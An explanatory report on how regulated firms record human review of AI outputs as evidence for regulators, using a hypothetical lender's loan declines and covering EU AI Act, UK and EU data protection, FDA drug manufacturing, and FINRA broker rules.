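# Audit trails that link AI outputs to human review as evidence for regulators

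## What a review record is and why regulators ask for one

Regulated firms increasingly use AI systems to score, draft and recommend, and many promise that a person will check the result before it takes effect. For example, a bank may have an underwriter review a model's lending recommendation, and a drug maker may have a quality specialist read a report that a language model drafted. A review record is the entry a firm stores for each check. It shows which AI output the person saw, what they decided, when, and why. An "AI output" is anything the system produces for use, such as a score, a recommendation, a draft document or a proposed action. The "reviewer" is the person who must consider that output before it takes effect.

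Regulators ask for these entries because they usually look at a decision long after it was made. An examiner (a regulator's inspector, supervisor or auditor who tests the firm's evidence) may question a refused loan six months after the lender sent the refusal letter. By then the underwriter has forgotten the case and the lender may have replaced the model, so the examiner depends almost entirely on what the lender stored at the time.

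### One loan application

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to read each loan application and recommend approving or declining it. An underwriter must review every recommended decline before the letter goes out. The lender handles 600 recommended declines each working day, or 12,000 in a 20-day month. One of them concerns an applicant who wants to replace a van.

| Step | What happens | Record it leaves |
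|---|---|---|
| Input, 9:02 | The applicant submits the form, and the lender's software fetches a credit report | A copy of both, as they stood at that minute |
| Output, 9:03 | The model recommends a decline for two reasons: card balances near their limits, and a short time in the current job | A log entry with the time, the model version, the input and the full output |
| Review, 10:40 | An underwriter opens the case and reads the recommendation beside the applicant's payslips | A log entry showing who opened which documents, and when |
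| Decision, 10:49 | The underwriter upholds the decline but strikes out the second reason, because the payslips show four years with one employer | The review record: the underwriter's name, the output under review, the decision, the time and the explanation |
| Letter, 11:30 | The letter system sends the refusal with the one remaining reason | A copy of the letter, the time of dispatch and the number of the decision behind it |

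The correction at 10:49 counts as an override, meaning a reviewer's decision to reject or change an AI output, even though the applicant still does not get the loan. The correction matters because the letter gives the applicant the reasons for the denial, and a model can reach a defensible decision but give poor reasons for it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real US mortgage applications and compared their reasons for denial with the lenders' reasons. The average overlap was between 0.21 and 0.40 on the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of reasons on both lists by the number on either. (Two lists of two reasons each, with one in common, would score 0.33.) The models were small, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and the lenders' stated reasons may not be the true ones. Still, an underwriter needs to check the model's reasons as well as its decision.

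### Logs, review records and audit trails

A log is a list of events that a system records automatically as it runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". An examiner can learn from the lender's log what the model recommended at 9:03 and who opened the file at 10:40, but not whether the underwriter agreed or why. If the file was open for nine minutes, the underwriter could have been reading it carefully or talking on the phone.

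The review record fills that gap for one output. But the examiner cannot tell from the record alone whether the letter followed the decision, or which model version produced the recommendation.

The examiner needs an audit trail for that, meaning linked records from which someone else can reconstruct one case from input to final action. NIST similarly defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record that lets a reader reconstruct events "from inception to result". To link the records, every row in the table above has to carry the same case number, and the review record has to identify one particular output. Without those references, the lender has five unconnected sets of records and cannot show that the 11:30 letter came from the 10:49 decision. An entry reading "approved" means little if nobody can tell what the reviewer approved. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity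 and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) makes a similar point about laboratory data, where the number 23 means nothing without a unit such as "mg".

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a scenario in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators need to know which model version was running, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved its release. In many firms, they write, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose an audit trail that records technical events and human approvals in one sequence.

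Most of the approvals in that proposal concern the system as a whole, meaning who allowed the model into service and for which customers. The invented lender needs both these entries and case-level ones, because a risk committee's approval of the model in March doesn't show that anyone looked at the van buyer's application in June. In *GenAI*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, makes monitoring suggestions that touch on both levels. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people review the outputs. FINRA does not prescribe a format for the record.

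### Three questions about a review

An examiner who picks out the van buyer's case can ask three things about it:

1. Did this output need a review?
2. Did the review happen before the lender used the output?
3. Could the review have changed the result?

The lender can settle whether the output needed a review by producing its oversight policy, which states who should review which outputs, and how. (The law may require more than the policy does.) Under the policy, an underwriter must look at every recommended decline. But suppose a software fault sends out all 600 letters with no review at all. The policy would read the same as before, so an examiner cannot use it to answer either of the other questions.

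Comparing the times shows whether the review came before use. The underwriter decided at 10:49, before the letter went out at 11:30. If the underwriter had reached the case at 2 p.m., the review might have been just as careful, but the applicant would already have had the refusal. For this reason, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, treats approval before an action and review after it as separate human roles. A late review can still catch an error and lead to a corrected letter, but it should not go into the file as an approval.

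Timestamps in the right order do not show that the review could have changed anything. Suppose the letter system sends every recommended decline at 11:30 regardless of what the underwriter enters. The timestamps would look correct, but the review would have no effect. It would also have no effect if underwriters lacked the authority to approve a loan that the model would refuse. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, classifies AI systems in finance by how much a firm lets them do: assist, recommend, act with approval, or act autonomously. Han argues that a firm must keep more evidence as it gives a system more authority. The lender's model is officially limited to recommending, but if the letter system never waits for the underwriter, the model acts autonomously, even if nobody at the lender decided that it should.

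Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can make a review ineffective even when the reviewer has full formal power to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. By its account, a person is responsible only if they understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. Operational oversight means review that meets this standard in daily work, where it can change the outcome. An examiner can check the power to intervene from permission settings and from cases where an override stopped a letter. Scrutiny is much harder to establish, because an underwriter who agrees after thinking and one who agrees out of habit press the same button. An audit trail does not remove this difficulty because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge,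 it establishes the sequence of events without showing that one caused another.

### Sign-off before AI

These demands all predate AI. In accounting, an audit trail lets an auditor follow a figure in the books back to the transaction behind it. The telecommunications standards body ATIS still includes this sense in its glossary, where one definition of *audit trail* is the records that a system generates from accounting operations as "the basis for audit".

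The closest ancestor of the review record comes from drug manufacturing. eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978), part of the US federal drug regulations, requires manufacturers to keep a record for every batch that identifies the people who performed each significant step and those who directly supervised or checked it. Under the current text, last amended in 2008, when a machine performs such a step, the record must identify the person who checked the machine's work. A companion rule, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, requires the quality control unit to review and approve the records before the manufacturer releases the batch.

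Brokers work under a looser requirement. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal, a qualified supervisor, to review all transactions in the firm's investment banking or securities business, and the review must be "evidenced in writing". Firms must also "establish, maintain, and enforce" their written procedures, so having a manual is not enough. But the paragraph on transactions does not require the review to come before the trade, and in practice a principal may initial a whole day's trades on one list. That signature is evidence that supervision took place, but weak evidence about any single trade. An underwriter who approved 60 declines with one click would leave the same kind of record.

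### What AI adds

Older sign-off systems depend on an inspector being able to go back and examine the process that produced the result. With AI, that process may have changed in the meantime, even if the firm did nothing unusual. Han simulated a routine refresh of a credit model by fitting a simple statistical model to 5,808 past records from real home-equity credit data, then refitting it to 7,745 without changing the code or the cut-offs. The two versions ranked risk almost equally well on 1,937 applications that had not been used to fit either one, but 23 applicants got a different action. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just across the cut-off of 0.55, which changed a denial to a referral.

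An examiner who reruns that case on the new version will get a referral and an explanation of a decision the lender never made. If the same share of the invented lender's 12,000 monthly recommendations changed, about 140 cases a month would be affected. The number would depend on how many applicants are close to a cut-off, since all 23 of Han's were.

When Han kept the old version, it reproduced the original denial exactly. A lender that runs its own model can also keep old versions, but this is often impossible with a model rented over the internet. Han also put 32 constructed financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in every case, but after that the match fell to 29 of the 32. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that providers can also update a model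 without notice, and recommends recording the model version and configuration with every output.

A language model may also answer the same question differently with no change of version. Engineers can switch off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words by setting its "temperature" to zero, but some variation usually remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. The size of the batch can alter that order, and it depends on how many other customers are using the server. Thinking Machines also showed how to write the calculations so that batch size doesn't affect the result, so providers can fix this.

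How much this matters to a lender depends on what counts as a difference. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent only 12.5% of the time. But their test counted any change of wording as a difference, and most changes of wording don't affect the decision. Changed decisions seem much rarer. In 960 runs of a hosted Claude model, Han saw the action change once, when a clear credit approval became a referral with a plausible reason attached. Han presents this as a counterexample to any guarantee of repetition and does not estimate a rate from it. Because regenerating an output could produce a different decision, the lender should store the output that the underwriter saw.

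Perfectly consistent answers would not prove much about quality either. One small model in Han's tests gave identical answers every time because it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the earlier credit model had denied.

Volume limits how long an underwriter can spend on each case. If ten underwriters share the lender's 600 daily recommendations, each gets 60, which allows eight minutes per case in an eight-hour day without a break. The underwriter who caught the error about the van buyer's job took nine minutes. A model can double its output overnight, but a lender cannot hire and train ten more underwriters that quickly. The obvious response is to send only some cases to a person and let the rest through. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on appointing competent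 ones. The lender would then have to change its policy, and the rule that picks the cases would become part of the evidence. The examiner will want to know why the software let through an application that no underwriter saw.

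## Finding which decisions need a record under AI and data protection law

If software decides an application that no underwriter saw, the lender needs to have worked out beforehand whether the law allows that. Two bodies of law bear on the answer in almost every industry. The EU AI Act regulates systems. It sorts them by purpose and puts duties on the companies that supply and use them. Data protection law regulates decisions about people, however simple the software behind them. One loan application can fall under both, so a firm has to work through five questions for each use of AI:

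1. Is the system high-risk under the AI Act, and what is the firm's role?
2. What must the logs hold, and who must oversee the system?
3. Which authorities can ask for the evidence?
4. Does the system make a significant decision about a person?
5. If it does, does someone play a meaningful part in that decision every time?

Suppose the invented lender takes applications from people in both the EU and the UK, so that all five apply to it.

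### Is the system high-risk?

Most of the Act's record-keeping duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the current Act, shows two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, including filtering job applications, pricing life and health insurance, and evaluating individuals' creditworthiness. The second covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The lender's model evaluates people's creditworthiness, so it is high-risk. The creditworthiness entry would not cover a model that scored only companies or a system for detecting financial fraud.

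The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies a system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds a model for its own underwriters is both. A lender that buys one is usually only a deployer, but it can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An underwriting team may make such a change when it starts asking the office chatbot who should get a loan.

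None of these duties applies yet. Annex III systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date. The amending regulation came out on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment did not change the requirements for logs and human oversight in Articles 12 and 14.

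If the lender puts its model into service before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Whether a routine refit on new data, like the one Han simulated, counts as a significant change is debatable. A lender that expects to replace its model every few years will lose that exemption anyway, so it gains little by designing a workflow around the exemption.

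### What must the logs hold?

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The log has to capture events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and the deployer's monitoring of it in daily use. For most systems the article stops there. It contains no list of fields and does not mention the reviewer. (Technical standards for logging go further.)

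The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. For those systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* page lists four things that the log must hold at a minimum:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border uses. Article 12(3)(d) requires the logs to identify those people.

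A lender could conclude that it need not record its underwriters' names. The drafters expressly required a reviewer's identity for one kind of system, which makes it hard to read the same duty into the general rule. However, the log must support the deployer's monitoring, and overrides are some of the best evidence of how a model is performing. If underwriters strike out "short time in the current job" forty times in a week, the model is probably misreading payslips. This could mean that the log must include each override and its reason, but not necessarily the underwriter's name. Article 12 also covers only the AI system's own log, and underwriters often enter their decisions in a separate case-management program.

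So a lender could probably comply with Article 12 without storing a single review record. It would then struggle to prove that it had complied with the articles on oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
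- disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case
- stop the system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. A year of review records that includes some declines the underwriters reversed would help to show that they had that authority and used it.

The Act does not require a person to review every output, except for biometric matches. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a deployer could argue that checking a sample and watching for unusual patterns is enough. Before first using a creditworthiness system, however, a lender must assess its impact on fundamental rights under Article 27, describe in the assessment how it will carry out human oversight, and send the results to the supervising authority. If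 the lender writes that an underwriter reviews every recommended decline, the authority will have that commitment on file when it examines the lender's practice.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender may therefore have lawfully deleted the log by the time an applicant complains in the seventh month, although six months looks short for a five-year loan. If the lender rents its model and the vendor holds the logs, the lender's duty to keep logs does not cover them. The vendor's instructions must, where relevant, describe how customers can collect and store logs, so the lender can check this before it signs. The six-month minimum does not cover review records kept in a separate program, so the lender has to set that period itself or take it from other law.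 The Act requires banks to keep even the logs under the record-keeping rules of financial services law.

### Who can ask for the evidence?

The lender's examiner under the AI Act will usually be its existing financial supervisor. Article 74 makes the national financial supervisor responsible for enforcement when a regulated financial institution uses a high-risk system in providing its services, though a member state may choose another body.

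The Act gives authorities more explicit rights against providers than against deployers. On a reasoned request, a provider must hand over the documents that demonstrate compliance and give access to the automatic logs it controls. Authorities can also obtain the system's training and testing data, but they can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. The Act also extends the EU's ordinary product-surveillance powers to deployers, so authorities can investigate a lender that only uses a model.

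Article 77 also gives a right to documents to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator investigating whether a model refuses more women. These bodies request the documents through the supervising authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if it doesn't already hold them. The right covers information and documentation under the Act, so it may not clearly extend to a review record that the lender keeps for its own purposes. The lender would often want to produce that record anyway, to show what its underwriters did.

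### Is it a significant decision?

Under data protection law, the test is the type of decision, regardless of the model's size or sophistication. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in an early post on auditing AI that these safeguards cannot be token gestures.

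The EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a person sign off later therefore does not by itself take the score outside the article.

The UK inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not reach back to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains. (The DUAA is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change.) The old rule was a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. The new one generally permits solely automated decisions if the firm puts safeguards in place:

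- Article 22A defines a significant decision and a solely automated one.
- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data.
- Article 22C sets out the safeguards.
- Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among the significant decisions made by automated decision-making (ADM). But it does not count every automated result as a decision. Software that rejects payment cards a business has already chosen not to accept is applying a person's decision, whereas a system that weighs someone's payment history to judge their risk is making one.

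A decision can be significant even if it is good news for the person affected. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), covers only adverse effects, but Article 22A does not contain the word "adverse". An automatic loan approval can therefore count, because it creates a contract and a debt. The lender's policy does not mention approvals.

### Does someone play a meaningful part in it?

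Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The firm must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, as in credit scoring. The ICO is wary of profiling because its complexity can make the result hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

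The ICO's draft guidance turns this into tests that the reviewer should meet for every decision:

| Test | What the ICO expects | What it would mean for the underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The review comes before the firm applies the decision to the person, while it can still change | The underwriter decides before the letter system sends anything |
| Power | The reviewer can influence the outcome and has the discretion and authority to alter it | The underwriter can approve a loan that the model would decline |
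| Training | The reviewer understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The underwriter knows, for example, that the model sometimes misreads job histories |
| Relevant data | The reviewer takes into account the data and factors behind the decision | The underwriter looks at the payslips and credit report as well as the score |

Designing or building a system doesn't count as human involvement in a decision, because it happens too early to influence a particular case. Only typing in the data doesn't count either. The ICO does count the involvement of an HR manager who warns an employee about lateness after an automated clocking-in system flags it, because the manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue the warning.

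Spot checks can't take the unsampled cases outside the UK rules on automated decisions. If the lender's underwriters sampled 30 of the 600 daily declines, the other 570 applicants would still have had no human involvement in their decisions. The sample might be good evidence of oversight under the AI Act, however.

The ICO's draft says that firms "should keep a record of how the human was involved". It uses "must" for timing, so the record looks like an expectation rather than a separate legal duty. The difference is small in practice, because the UK GDPR requires firms to be able to demonstrate their compliance, and a lender that relies on human involvement has little other evidence. The draft prescribes no minimum review time and no fields for the record. It leaves open, for instance, whether a 40-second look at an obvious decline can be meaningful.

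The guidance is still a draft. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The Information Commission has since replaced the ICO, with the same powers, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The previous version remains available until the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) states that the draft will also feed into a statutory code of practice, which the regulator must prepare under regulations in force since May.

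Firms have good reason to act on the draft anyway, because the phrase "meaningful human involvement" is already in the law and the ICO's older guidance also rejected token involvement. The details could still change, especially the advice on training. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity.

It is hard to tell from surveys how many firms would pass these tests. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of UK financial firms used AI. Some 55% of the applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Whether the rest of that 55% count as solely automated in law depends on what the people involved do. The ICO also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers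 that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. That inference is weak, since the ICO's own work on recruitment found employers who said the same while managers rubber-stamped rejections.

### Review every decision, or accept automation?

Under UK law, the lender can therefore either show that someone meaningfully reviewed each significant decision, which takes those decisions outside Article 22C, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which is about hiring, gives employers the same choice. Accepting that decisions are automated is lawful, and for some firms it would describe their current practice more accurately.

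If the lender accepts automation, it must give each applicant information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. A general paragraph in a privacy notice doesn't give enough information about the decision. In a loan example in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the applicant might need to know which data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found.

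The ICO uses two terms that are easily confused. "Human involvement" takes place while the firm is making the decision and determines whether the decision counts as automated. "Human intervention" takes place afterwards, when someone asks for a review of an automated decision. The person who intervenes needs much the same authority, training and access to data as a reviewer, and must consider any new evidence from the applicant. The firm has one month to act on a request, with up to two more if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

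A lender that accepts automation still needs records, but different ones. The ICO says a firm's system should be able to produce an audit trail of the key decision points behind each decision, and the firm should record how a person reviewed any challenge. It also advises firms to track the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

Reviewing 12,000 recommended declines a month takes 1,600 hours at eight minutes a case. If the lender instead automates the declines and 5% of applicants challenge them, the 600 reviews take 300 hours, even at half an hour each. Each challenged case also gets much more time than it would have had in the daily queue.

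Automation is worse for applicants who don't challenge a refusal. Under the review policy, an underwriter struck out the false claim about the van buyer's job before the letter went out. If the process had been automated, the letter would have included that claim along with the other reason, and the applicant would have had to notice the mistake and send in the payslips. Many people who are refused apply elsewhere instead. This is a strong argument for keeping the review for borderline cases, or for a model that often gives bad reasons.

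A lender is in the worst position if it claims human review but cannot show it. If underwriters clicked through the declines without considering them, the decisions were solely automated. The lender would then have made thousands of them without telling applicants about their rights or giving them a way to challenge the result. It can reduce this risk by keeping its underwriters and also offering the safeguards to everyone. Those steps may not be enough when a decision rests even partly on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, because Article 22B limits solely automated decisions of that kind. For example, if the model uses union dues shown on a payslip and the human review turns out to be a formality, the lender needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

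A lender has less choice with applicants in the EU, because Article 22 of the GDPR still requires one of its three grounds before a firm can automate the decision. If the lender relies on its contract with the applicant, it has to argue that automation is necessary, which is harder when its ten underwriters do the same job by hand. Even if it tells applicants that the model decided, from December 2027 the AI Act will still require it to have competent people who can override or stop the model.

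### The lender's other uses of AI

The answers to the same questions differ for other software in the same building. In the table, software is assumed to act on its own unless otherwise noted.

| Use | High-risk under the AI Act? | Solely automated significant decision in the UK? | Evidence the lender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends a decline, and an underwriter reviews it | Yes | No, if the review is meaningful | System log and a review record for every case |
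| Model approves a loan and sets the amount | Yes | Probably | System log, the explanation given to the applicant, and a record of any challenge |
| Fraud model freezes an account | No, because of the fraud exception | It can be | The explanation and a record of any challenge |
| Fixed rule rejects applicants under 18 | No, because the software infers nothing | Probably not, because a person already made the choice | The rule, its date and who approved it |
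| Language model summarises payslips for the underwriter | Probably, if the summary helps to assess creditworthiness | No, if the underwriter's review is meaningful | The summary the underwriter saw, linked to the payslips and the decision |

The fraud model shows why a firm must check data protection law as well as the AI Act. The Act's entry on credit excludes fraud detection, but a frozen account can leave someone unable to pay rent, and the ICO gives such a freeze as an example of what can be a significant decision.

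Approvals are the easiest decisions to miss, because people rarely complain about getting a loan. But an applicant who asks for £9,000 may get only £4,000, and the lender's system would record that as an approval. The ICO advises a firm to apply the safeguards to all its decisions unless it can confidently separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't. A lender that reviews only the outputs labelled "decline" is relying on the label to separate them, and would miss the applicant who got £4,000.

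## What rules in medicines, finance and health insurance add

Drug makers, brokers, banks and health insurers must follow the rules of their own industries as well as the AI Act and data protection law. These industry rules cover who must approve a piece of work and what records the firm must keep, and they still apply when an AI does the work.

Some of the documents that apply in these industries are binding rules, which a regulator can penalise a firm for breaking. Others are guidance on how a regulator interprets the rules or what it considers good practice. A firm may depart from guidance if it can justify doing so. Most of the binding rules don't mention AI, and most of the documents that do are guidance or drafts. US health insurance is the exception, because several states have passed statutes on using AI in decisions about medical care.

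### Medicines

A drug maker might use two AI tools. One examines photographs of filled vials and marks each vial "accept" or "reject". The other, a language model, drafts deviation reports, which explain departures from the approved manufacturing process.

In the US, eCFR's binding *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every drug maker to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject each drug product. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects the product's identity, strength, quality or purity. If a language model drafts a new cleaning procedure, the unit must approve or reject it, just as if an engineer had written it. The unit's own procedures must be in writing, and the firm must follow them.

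According to eCFR, one person must prepare and sign the master production record (the template for making every batch), and a second must independently check and sign it. If a language model writes the template, one specialist's signature is therefore not enough. The specialist who prompted the model could sign as the preparer, but someone else would still have to check the template and sign it. Laboratory tests also need a second person's initials to show that someone reviewed the original records for accuracy and completeness.

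The drug maker must also thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, extend the investigation to other batches that may be affected, and write down the conclusions. The language model can draft the report, but if the draft states that no other batches were affected, someone needs to have looked at those batches. Checking only that the report reads well does not meet the regulation's requirements.

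The firm must keep batch records for at least one year after the batch expires. Some over-the-counter drugs don't need an expiry date, and for those the period is three years after distribution.

### Electronic signatures and the missing draft

Part 11 of the same title of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets the rules for electronic versions of these records. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules already require. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. An inspector can therefore tell whether a quality specialist wrote, reviewed or approved a deviation report.

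Part 11 doesn't limit how fast people sign. Someone who signs several records in one sitting must enter a full set of credentials, such as a user ID and password, for the first signature, but only one credential for each signature after that. A specialist could approve 60 reports in ten minutes by retyping a password, and each signature would have the required form.

Part 11 also requires a secure audit trail that records when operators create, change or delete an electronic record. Changes must not hide the earlier entries. But this audit trail covers only the record's history and doesn't have to link the record to the AI output behind it.

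Suppose the specialist copies the model's draft from a chat window, corrects two errors and pastes the result into the quality system. The Part 11 audit trail begins with the pasted text. An inspector would see a finished report under the specialist's name but no sign of the corrections, which were the best evidence of a real review. No FDA rule clearly requires the firm to keep the first draft, so the firm would have to choose to keep it.

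The FDA uses discretion in enforcing certain Part 11 provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide for IT staff. That discretion doesn't extend to the underlying drug rules. A gap in an audit trail may therefore go unpunished, but a missing quality-unit approval is still a violation.

### The European annexes

The EU also has a binding directive with more detailed guidance beneath it. *Article 9 Documentation*, part of the EU's 2017 directive on manufacturing practice, requires manufacturers to keep batch documents for at least one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer. For a medicine with a two-year shelf life, that means about five years, compared with about three in the US. For one with a five-year shelf life, both periods are about six years. The article also requires audit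 trails for electronic data. Member states apply the directive through national law.

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the current guidance on computerised systems, advises firms to use a risk assessment to decide whether to build in an audit trail of changes and deletions. Firms should document the reason for each change, which Part 11 does not require, and review the audit trails regularly. A system that records the release of a batch should let only a Qualified Person certify it. This is the named professional who is legally responsible for certification in the EU. The vial-inspection model can influence the Qualified Person's decision, but the system should not let the model certify the batch.

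A draft revision of *Annex 11* from PIC/S, an international network of drug inspectorates, largely removes the risk-based option. Systems holding data that users can change should automatically log every manual interaction, and nobody should be able to edit the log. When someone changes a value, the system should prompt them for the reason. Someone not involved in the activity should review the audit trail, normally before the firm releases the batch. If anyone alters a record after a reviewer has signed it, the record should appear as unsigned.

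PIC/S's *Annex 22*, also a draft, would be the first annex specifically on AI. It covers models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models should not keep learning while in service, and they should always give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. The exclusion appears to follow from the requirement for repeatable output, but because the draft names language models explicitly, it would still exclude one made perfectly repeatable, which Thinking Machines showed to be possible.

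Language models may do non-critical work if a qualified and trained person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. It could be hard to decide whether the deviation tool's work is non-critical. Tidying the wording of a report probably is. But if the tool also proposes risk ratings, it could directly affect product quality when a low rating means that nobody investigates further.

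Under the draft's main provisions on human review, a firm may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then treat that person, the operator, as part of the process. It should describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records of the review. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the operator may have to review every output. For the vial model, the firm could either test it on a large and varied set of vials or have a technician confirm the results and monitor the technician's consistency. The second option may cost less at first, but its costs continue.

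Monitoring matters because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the firm later grouped the ratings by site, it found that every deviation from one site had been rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", but this was a packaging site. The account comes from one consultant and the client is unnamed, but the mechanism is believable. The firm could find the error only because its records included the site and the rating for every case.

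The final content and publication date of Annex 22 are uncertain. The public consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari, and the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the end of 2026 as the target for sending the Commission final texts of both annexes. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22.

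The ban on language models in critical uses may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing the ban after respondents to the consultation supported allowing generative AI. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to gather expert evidence for the annex. If the final text replaces the ban with safeguards, these will probably include human review, and drug makers will then need records of that review for critical uses.

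### Securities

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA both have binding rules for US brokers on records. FINRA requires a registered principal to review transactions, whether a person or an AI suggested the trade. Its rules on messages to customers depend on the size of the audience.

Under FINRA's rules, if a written message goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a principal must in most cases approve it before the firm first uses it. The firm must record the principal's name and the approval date. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, and the firm can review a risk-based selection of them, often after they are sent. The record of that review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. Merely opening a message is not sufficient review, so a log of opened files would not meet the requirement.

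Language models make this boundary harder to apply. Suppose a broker uses one to write to 40 clients about the same fund, with a different opening and example in each letter. The firm could treat the letters as 40 separate pieces of correspondence, but an examiner could reasonably treat them as one message to 40 people, which a principal should have approved first. If the substance is the same, the firm would be safer getting the approval.

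SEC Rule 17a-4 sets most of the retention periods for brokers. They must keep business communications for three years, and ledgers and daily trade records for six. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. If a FINRA rule requires a record but no rule gives a period, the firm must keep it for six years. Brokers must also keep each version of their supervisory manual until three years after they stop using it, so an examiner can compare what a principal did with the procedures in force at the time.

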